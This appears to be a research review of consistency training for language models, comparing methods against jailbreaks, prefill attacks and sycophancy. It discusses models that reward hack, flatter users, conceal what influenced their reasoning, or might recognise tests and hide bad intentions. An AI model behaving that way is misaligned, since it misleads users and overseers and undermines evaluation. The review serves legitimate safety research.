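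The trade-off was reversed on Gemma 3 4B. Targets from Gemma 2 cut attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, but the model answered fewer harmless requests. On all three models tested, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with older targets than with BCT.

The size of the gap between the models probably explains much of the difference, but Irpan and colleagues didn't vary it systematically. They also leave open whether the harm comes from lower quality or just from an unfamiliar style of writing. The evidence doesn't show that a developer with responses from a recent model needs to regenerate them.

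### Training on the model's own mistakes

In BCT, the response in each training example is already good from its first word. The model never practises recovering from the mistakes that it makes when a cue is present. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this by having the model write its own response to the perturbed prompt at every step. The frozen original then reads the clean prompt followed by that response, and gives each token a probability. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) penalises

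ln p(token | perturbed prompt) − ln q(token | clean prompt)

averaged over responses from the model in training. If the model starts to defer to the user's opinion, those words get a low probability from the original, which has no opinion to defer to, and the update makes them less likely.

BCT estimates KL(q‖p) because its responses come from the original, while OPCT estimates the reverse, KL(p‖q). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) proves that in each case the token-level terms sum to a KL divergence over whole responses.

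In the voice-command example, KL(q‖p) mainly penalises the perturbed output for making the correct reading too rare, while KL(p‖q) mainly penalises it for making the email search too common. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the BCT direction makes a model cover all the responses the original might give, while the OPCT direction lets it settle on one good response and ignore the rest.

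Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, and tested them on 6,000 others. The table gives the biased reasoning rate.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

OPCT left less than half as much bias as BCT on two models and about half as much on the third. After OPCT, the models chose the user's wrong answer 8.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 15.4% before training. Most of the remaining errors are ones the models also make without a suggestion.

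The comparison favours OPCT somewhat. OPCT used four fresh responses per prompt, while BCT used a single response per question, and the Qwen and Nemotron targets always took the most probable token, which broke the exact link to a KL penalty. OPCT is also much more expensive. According to the paper, a sycophancy run cost about $17 and took about 16 hours, compared with $1.50 and less than half an hour for BCT.

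### What on-policy training costs in ability

Han and colleagues trained models to resist adversarial framing using only 100 harmful requests. Both methods stopped almost all of a fixed set of new attacks. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, with up to 40 attempts per request. The other columns give scores on difficult science questions, mathematics problems and a test of exact instruction-following after the same training.

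| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
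| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT gave the better defence on the Qwen models. The attack figures come from the paper's detailed results, which don't match the BCT averages in its abstract and main text, but OPCT is ahead in all of these figures. The attacks all relied on invented roles and scenarios, so the near-perfect defence may not extend to other kinds of attack.

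BCT does extreme damage to gpt-oss-20b. The model scores 3.5% on the science questions, where random guessing would score 25%, so it is mostly failing to give a usable answer. Its perfect defence is worth little because the same failure keeps it from giving harmful answers.

OPCT preserved much more of that model's ability, but it did have side effects, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on following instructions.

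BCT's collapse may be due more to this training recipe than to the method. The BCT models trained on the same 100 refusals five to nine times, at ten times OPCT's learning rate. Irpan and colleagues used one pass over about a thousand examples, and Chua and colleagues used ordinary instructions for half their training data. Neither group saw a comparable collapse. A fairer test would include the same share of ordinary instructions in the training data for both methods, and would also test DPO, which Han and colleagues left out.

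### Which internal states to align

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more parts of the model and more kinds of cue. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, in which every token draws information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each token separately.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention weights between the clean and perturbed prompts. Each token's weights are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and AttCT can use JS divergence to measure the difference. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) instead measures the angle between the MLP's internal values on the two prompts. Both methods compare only the tokens that the prompts share, and both use the original model as the fixed reference.

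The first two rows of the table are averages over five models, and the last two are for Gemma models with 27 billion parameters. Lower values are better throughout.

| Cue and measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion: share of the original bias remaining | 100% | 78% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Adversarial framing: attack success on ClearHarm | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
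| Planted start of the reply, Llama-3.1-8B: rise in compliance | 52% | 0% | 50% | – | 46% |
| Twenty rejections in a row: replies that read as highly distressed | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Facts about a harmful figure: replies in that persona | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |

Aligning internal states worked best against user opinions. The opinion is a short addition to an otherwise identical question, so nearly every token that matters has a counterpart in the prompt without the opinion.

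Gautam and colleagues found that BCT did poorly on opinions and framing, but Irpan and colleagues found it as good as ACT on opinions and far better on framing. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Gautam and colleagues undertrained BCT. They report tuning their two new methods but not BCT, whereas Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method. The ranking in the first two rows is therefore weak evidence against BCT.

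The other cues give a stronger reason to choose BCT. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the planted words don't change the internal states on the prompt. A loss that compares those states is zero from the start, and the model learns nothing from it. BCT trains on the output after the planted words, where the attack takes effect, and it reduced the rise in compliance to zero on both models tested. This version of BCT also included a small amount of training on ready-made refusals, so it was not purely label-free.

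### Where alignment made things worse

ACT raised the success rate of prefill attacks on Gemma 3 27B from 36% to 80%. Gautam and colleagues don't explain the increase, which is puzzling because ACT's loss carries almost no signal here. The test had only 50 prompts, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The failure under repeated rejection is easier to explain. The researchers told the model twenty times that its answer was wrong, whatever it said. All three internal methods increased the share of distressed replies on everyday requests, from 62% to between 85% and 90%. The cue here is the whole conversation, most of which has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss doesn't specify what the internal states should be there. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions also rose to 78%, so part of the increase probably comes from fine-tuning in general. BCT,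 which had a calm reply as its target, eliminated the problem.

AttCT more than halved attack success on ClearHarm for both Gemma 3 models but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B already refused almost everything, which left only 65 usable training requests, compared with 137 to 175 for the other models. Repeating so few examples for the same number of steps may have caused the increase.

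In the persona test, the prompt contained up to 32 harmless biographical facts that together pointed to a notorious figure. MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any persona, but when the facts described admirable figures, the average rating of the model's answers for good values fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. BCT, trained on facts about a single person, suppressed all 44 personas without that drop.

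### What carries over between cues

Gautam and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B on cues it had not been trained on. BCT on adversarial framing reduced the bias from user opinions by 58%. They suggest that both cues exert the same kind of misleading pressure, which the model learns to resist. That explanation is doubtful, because the same training did not reduce the model's vulnerability to adversarial framing itself. Attack success on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%.

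Training with MLPCT on user opinions lowered the success of prefill attacks from 52% to 34% but raised the average distress score under repeated rejection from 4.50 to 5.91 out of 10. As a side effect of BCT on repeated rejection, the model's rating for good values fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the biographical facts came after the question instead of before it. The model had apparently learned to stay cooperative under pressure, which is the wrong response when it is told to play a villain.

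It is unclear how that training affects the model's responses to harmful requests, because the paper reports 0.87 in one place as the share of attacks that succeeded and in another as the share of requests that the model refused. Until the researchers resolve this discrepancy, the result can't show whether the training helped or hurt.

Transfer between forms of sycophancy was also limited. A separate test measured whether models adapt their stated views to a user's described identity and politics, with 50% agreement meaning no sycophancy. Before training, the models agreed with the user 90% of the time. After training, the averages were still between 78% and 84%, even for the methods that had removed nearly all the bias from suggested answers.

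Combining methods didn't widen the protection. Gautam and colleagues alternated between pairs of internal losses, or applied one after the other, but this rarely beat the stronger method alone on user opinions. These methods overlap heavily, and training with any of the three internal losses also reduced the other two. Copying a single internal state from an ACT-trained Gemma 3 4B into the original recovered 78% of the gain on questions that only the trained model got right. BCT changes the same residual stream in a different direction, so pairing it with an internal method seems more promising. However, Irpan and colleagues made the only such attempt on adversarial framing, and it gained nothing over BCT alone.

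## When does training for consistency do harm?

Consistency training does harm when a model already behaves badly on clean prompts, because it spreads that behaviour to other wordings. It also does harm when the perturbed prompt should get a different answer, because the model learns to ignore a difference that matters.

### Copying bad behaviour

BCT can make a model worse because its loss does not measure which behaviour is better. Suppose a model gives reckless financial advice in 10% of its replies to ordinary questions, and in 60% when the user mentions a taste for risk. Perfect BCT would lower the 60% to 10%. But if the two rates were reversed, BCT would raise the rate for users who mention a taste for risk from 10% to 60%.

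Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, which gave them 108 test models. Each had one of four faults:

- reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests
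- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, here risky financial advice, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations
- reliance on a spurious correlation, here between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a good rating
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five of these train the model on new answers it writes itself. For example, the model may take the most confident of three answers, keep only answers that agree across several formats, or revise its first draft. The other two methods are BCT and ACT. As a control, they trained models on a single answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable token, with no selection or revision.

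The second column of figures covers all seven methods. The last three columns give the average change in percentage points, and a minus sign means less misbehaviour.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, control | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −7.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −0.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
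| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | +1.2 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | −0.7 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of the runs. That count may exaggerate the problem, because the runs without a reduction include any in which the model confirmed every wrong answer both before and after training. The average change in sycophancy is a safer guide, and it ranged from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 7.8 points across the five methods that train on new answers.

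### Does choosing among answers cause the change?

Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases misbehaviour if high-scoring answers misbehave more often than low-scoring ones, and reduces it if they misbehave less often.

Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant. The model gives in to the user in 60% of the confident answers and 20% of the hesitant ones, which is 40% of all answers. If the developer draws three answers and keeps the most confident, the kept answer will be a confident one seven times out of eight. The model then gives in 55% of the time (⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 20%), and with eight draws the figure is almost 60%. If the two rates were reversed, three draws would lower the figure from 40% to 25%. If they were equal, selection would make no difference.

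Africa and Mani found that the rate of misbehaviour usually varied by less than ten points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so selecting answers by score should have had little effect. Against reward hacking, drawing a single answer worked about as well as choosing among up to sixteen, and the control also reduced reward hacking in 14 of 20 runs. Much of the improvement evidently came from training on the model's own answers, whether or not a consistency rule had chosen them.

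Reward hacking may be fragile because it takes many forms, while sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. When a small and a large model wrote training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model under different wordings.

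The cause of the rise in sycophancy is less clear. Africa and Mani attribute it partly to selection, because the control left the average almost unchanged. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that scores barely predicted sycophancy. The largest rise among the five answer-writing methods came from having the model revise its draft, which involves no choice between candidates. Only one of the five differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison.

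Using a separate reward model to choose the answers, which is common when companies train commercial models, also increased sycophancy, but by less. Sycophancy rose by 1.5 points on average and fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

### How far to trust the BCT and ACT results

BCT and ACT produced the largest reductions in reward hacking, but they also seem to have badly damaged the models. After training, models averaged 25.7% on MMLU with BCT and 28.2% with ACT, where guessing would give 25%. On a set of difficult science questions, BCT models averaged 1.5%, far below chance, so they mostly failed to give a usable answer. A model in that state may stop reward hacking because it can no longer do the task.

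The paper's figures conflict on how much of this damage is specific to BCT and ACT. In one table, the five answer-writing methods average about 52% on MMLU. Another table, which breaks the same number of runs down by model, implies an average of about 33%.

How the prompts were paired may have contributed. In the sycophancy example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the other prompt, the user claims it is 14, explains why, and asks whether this is right. The two prompts end in completely different words, yet both losses compare positions counted from the end. If those positions contained unrelated tokens, the training could have taught the models nonsense. The paper's appendix also describes BCT as matching next-token probabilities at these positions, whereas Chua and colleagues trained on whole responses.

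### Why did BCT reduce sycophancy elsewhere?

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with earlier studies to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues applied BCT and ACT to ordinary models, which usually answer well when the user gives no opinion, so training them to copy the clean response helped. The deliberately sycophantic models were often trained to copy bad responses.

A comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. With the five answer-writing methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version but fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and human preferences. This earlier training appears to protect against the problem, at least in that model.

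The explanation fits BCT less well. A clean prompt that contains no opinion gives the model nothing to agree with, so the response can be wrong or flattering but can't defer to the user's answer. The BCT result is weak evidence of harm, since sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which is compatible with chance. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 ACT runs, but the damage to the models makes that result hard to interpret. Neither result gives a strong reason to doubt that BCT reduces sycophancy in an ordinary, well-behaved model.

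It is also unclear how well deliberately induced faults represent those that arise naturally. The sycophantic models trained on only about 20 problems, repeated ten times, in which the user was always right. That could easily make them agree more rigidly than models that become sycophantic through ordinary training. Africa and Mani also excluded models that failed to learn the intended fault, and they didn't test models that deceive deliberately.

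The pattern may also change with model size. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, the answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, although they usually reduced it in smaller models. Each combination was run only once, so the reversal is not established, but it is a reason to test large models separately.

### When an alarm becomes a reminder

A perturbation can also change which answer is right. This may have happened when "create an alarm for today at ten am" became "set a reminder for today at ten am". After PPCL, the model set an alarm for both, which Qiang and colleagues present as a successful repair. If the user wanted a calendar entry, the training replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

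The error comes from the labels, since every perturbed command kept the intent label of its original. The rule protecting words closely tied to the intent applied only to synonym and oronym substitutions, so the paraphrasing model could replace "alarm".

Their similarity filter could not reliably catch this, because it averages over the whole sentence and the intent depends on one word. The two versions have eight words each and share five. Suppose the shared words score 1 each, and the pairs "create" and "set" and "an" and "a" score 0.95 each. The average is then 0.86, above the 0.85 threshold, even if "alarm" and "reminder" score zero. Longer commands make the problem worse, since each word has less effect on the average.

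Data augmentation has the same fault because it trains on the same copied label. Dropping the labels for perturbed commands and keeping only the penalty wouldn't solve the problem either, because the penalty would still make the two outputs more similar.

The test can't reveal the harm, because the perturbed test commands were labelled by the same rule. A model that confuses reminders with alarms scores higher on such a pair than one that distinguishes them, so its PDR falls and the change counts as recovery. Nobody has measured how many of the paraphrases are mislabelled in this way. The original PDR for intents on paraphrases was only 8.62%, so even a small share of wrong labels could account for a noticeable part of the drop.

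### Excessive invariance

Researchers who study image recognition call this kind of failure excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network learn other features once it can classify its training images from one. They propose an extended loss that encourages the network to use every relevant feature.

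Training a model to ignore meaningless changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) altered images so that their correct label changed but the classifier's answer did not. Classifiers trained to withstand small, meaningless alterations were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

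Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the fault. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that a model can ignore changes large enough to alter an image's meaning and still fit all its training data, provided that the data contain no two similar images with different labels. A voice assistant's training data would have the same gap if they contained no pairs such as "set an alarm for ten" and "set a reminder for ten". If the data include both, labelled with different intents, a model that treats them alike must get at least one wrong, and the cross-entropy loss will penalise the error.

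*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) provides direct evidence from language too. It distinguishes fickleness, where a model changes its answer although the meaning is the same, from obstinacy, where it keeps its answer although the meaning has changed. On two tests of whether a pair of sentences mean the same thing, models that became more robust to synonyms became worse at noticing antonyms. When a negation was added or removed, there was a trade-off on one of those tests but no significant trade-off on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

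### Do models that resist users also ignore evidence?

The same trade-off can arise when developers train a model to resist a user's opinion. The user may be wrong, but may also supply a fact that the model lacks.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. They then used DPO to train the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both.

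The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the four datasets. A good result is a fall in the first column of figures and a rise in the other two.

| Dataset and training | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself after a user's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, resist pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact checking, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
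| Arithmetic reasoning, resist pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Arithmetic reasoning, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On fact checking, training only on resistance made the model much worse at accepting evidence, and training on examples of both resistance and acceptance almost entirely fixed this. On arithmetic, the combined training made the model give in more often than before. Across all models and datasets, training on resistance alone succeeded in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those the model accepted at least one kind of note less often. Some of the losses were only a point or two, but the largest would make a model much less useful.

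Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. They did not test BCT, but this fine-tuning is similar because it also teaches the model to keep its original answer under pressure. The difference is that they selected cases where that answer was correct.

Current commercial models differ greatly in how far they defer to others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's conflicting answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same answer came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. The conflicting answer was correct for half of the questions, so a model that rarely adopts it misses many useful corrections but is also rarely misled.

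Shapira and colleagues found a similar link within individual models. Telling a model to resist users' opinions also made it less willing to accept answers from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also weakened their response to reliable corrections. BCT and ACT could affect the same mechanism, but that remains to be tested.

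The evidence on BCT and ACT points to a real but unmeasured risk. Chua and colleagues found that BCT reduced accuracy on tasks where the model had to repeat a user's mistakes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much, and that they did not test for this exhaustively.

Training on whole responses may also make a model conceal what influenced it. The clean prompt doesn't contain the user's opinion, so the clean response never mentions it, and BCT trains the model not to mention it either. If the opinion still affects the answer, someone reading the model's reasoning is less likely to notice. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* avoids this by matching only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour, such as picking the suggested option. In two open models, this reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues about as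 much as standard consistency training did, while largely preserving the models' tendency to mention them.

### The case for optimising consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should still train directly for consistency, because many faults can't be seen in any single answer. A reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until it is compared with the opposite reply, given to a user with the opposite opinion. Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise that contradiction directly. They also doubt that more data alone will solve the problem, since developers have already used much of the easily obtained text.

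Their proposal covers more than identical answers. The developer specifies how the prompts are related and how the responses should then be related. The responses score 0 if they satisfy the required relation and −1 if they don't. Two paraphrases should get the same answer, and a model that accepts a statement should reject one that contradicts it. A voice assistant could have a rule that an alarm and a reminder for ten o'clock have the same time but different intents, which would correct the mistake in PPCL's example.

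Pres and colleagues expect such relations to be easier to specify than correct answers, and suggest using language models to judge whether two responses are consistent. That is plausible for many tasks, but the developer must also know which relation applies to a pair of prompts. In the example of the alarm and the reminder, an automatic check got the relation wrong by accepting the two as equivalent.

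Pres and colleagues note that consistency training doesn't have to teach a model new behaviour, because it constrains what the model can already do. This makes training data easy to produce, but it also means the method can entrench an existing fault. They cite the finding on sycophancy themselves, and they don't argue for perfect consistency. They leave open when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

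A more speculative risk is that strong pressure to behave consistently in every context might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and hide bad intentions. One reply is that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour should be easier to audit. Both claims concern much broader training than a penalty on paraphrased prompts.

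### Safeguards

The most direct protection against copying bad behaviour is to filter the clean responses, as Irpan and colleagues did for adversarial framing. A person still has to decide what counts as good behaviour. When a fault is as widespread as sycophancy was in the deliberately trained models, filtering might leave too few examples. Africa and Mani recommend correcting such faults before consistency training.

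The check on perturbed prompts should test whether the correct answer is still the same, not whether the sentences are similar. A person or a capable language model could read "set a reminder for today at ten am" and judge whether an alarm would satisfy the request. When that judgment is unclear, a developer who can generate another paraphrase automatically loses little by dropping the pair.

A finite penalty weight also limits the damage from such pairs, as in Yang and colleagues' theory. In PPCL, however, lowering that weight (λ3) does not stop the model from training on any wrong labels through the loss term L_P.

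Contrasting examples address excessive invariance more directly. The training data can include both paraphrases that should get the same answer and near-identical prompts that should get different answers, such as commands that differ only in whether they say "alarm" or "reminder". The equivalent for resistance to users is to include some prompts with unsupported opinions and others with sound evidence. Ma and colleagues' results show that this can work very well on one dataset and fail on another, so the mixture needs testing.

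Developers should run those tests after consistency training, on a model of the size they intend to release, and include cases where the model ought to change its answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had a hesitant user suggest the right answer. Three models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning to encourage careful reasoning, accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of these corrections. A developer could run the same test before and after BCT, and a fall in the acceptance rate would show that the model had learned to ignore users even when they were right.
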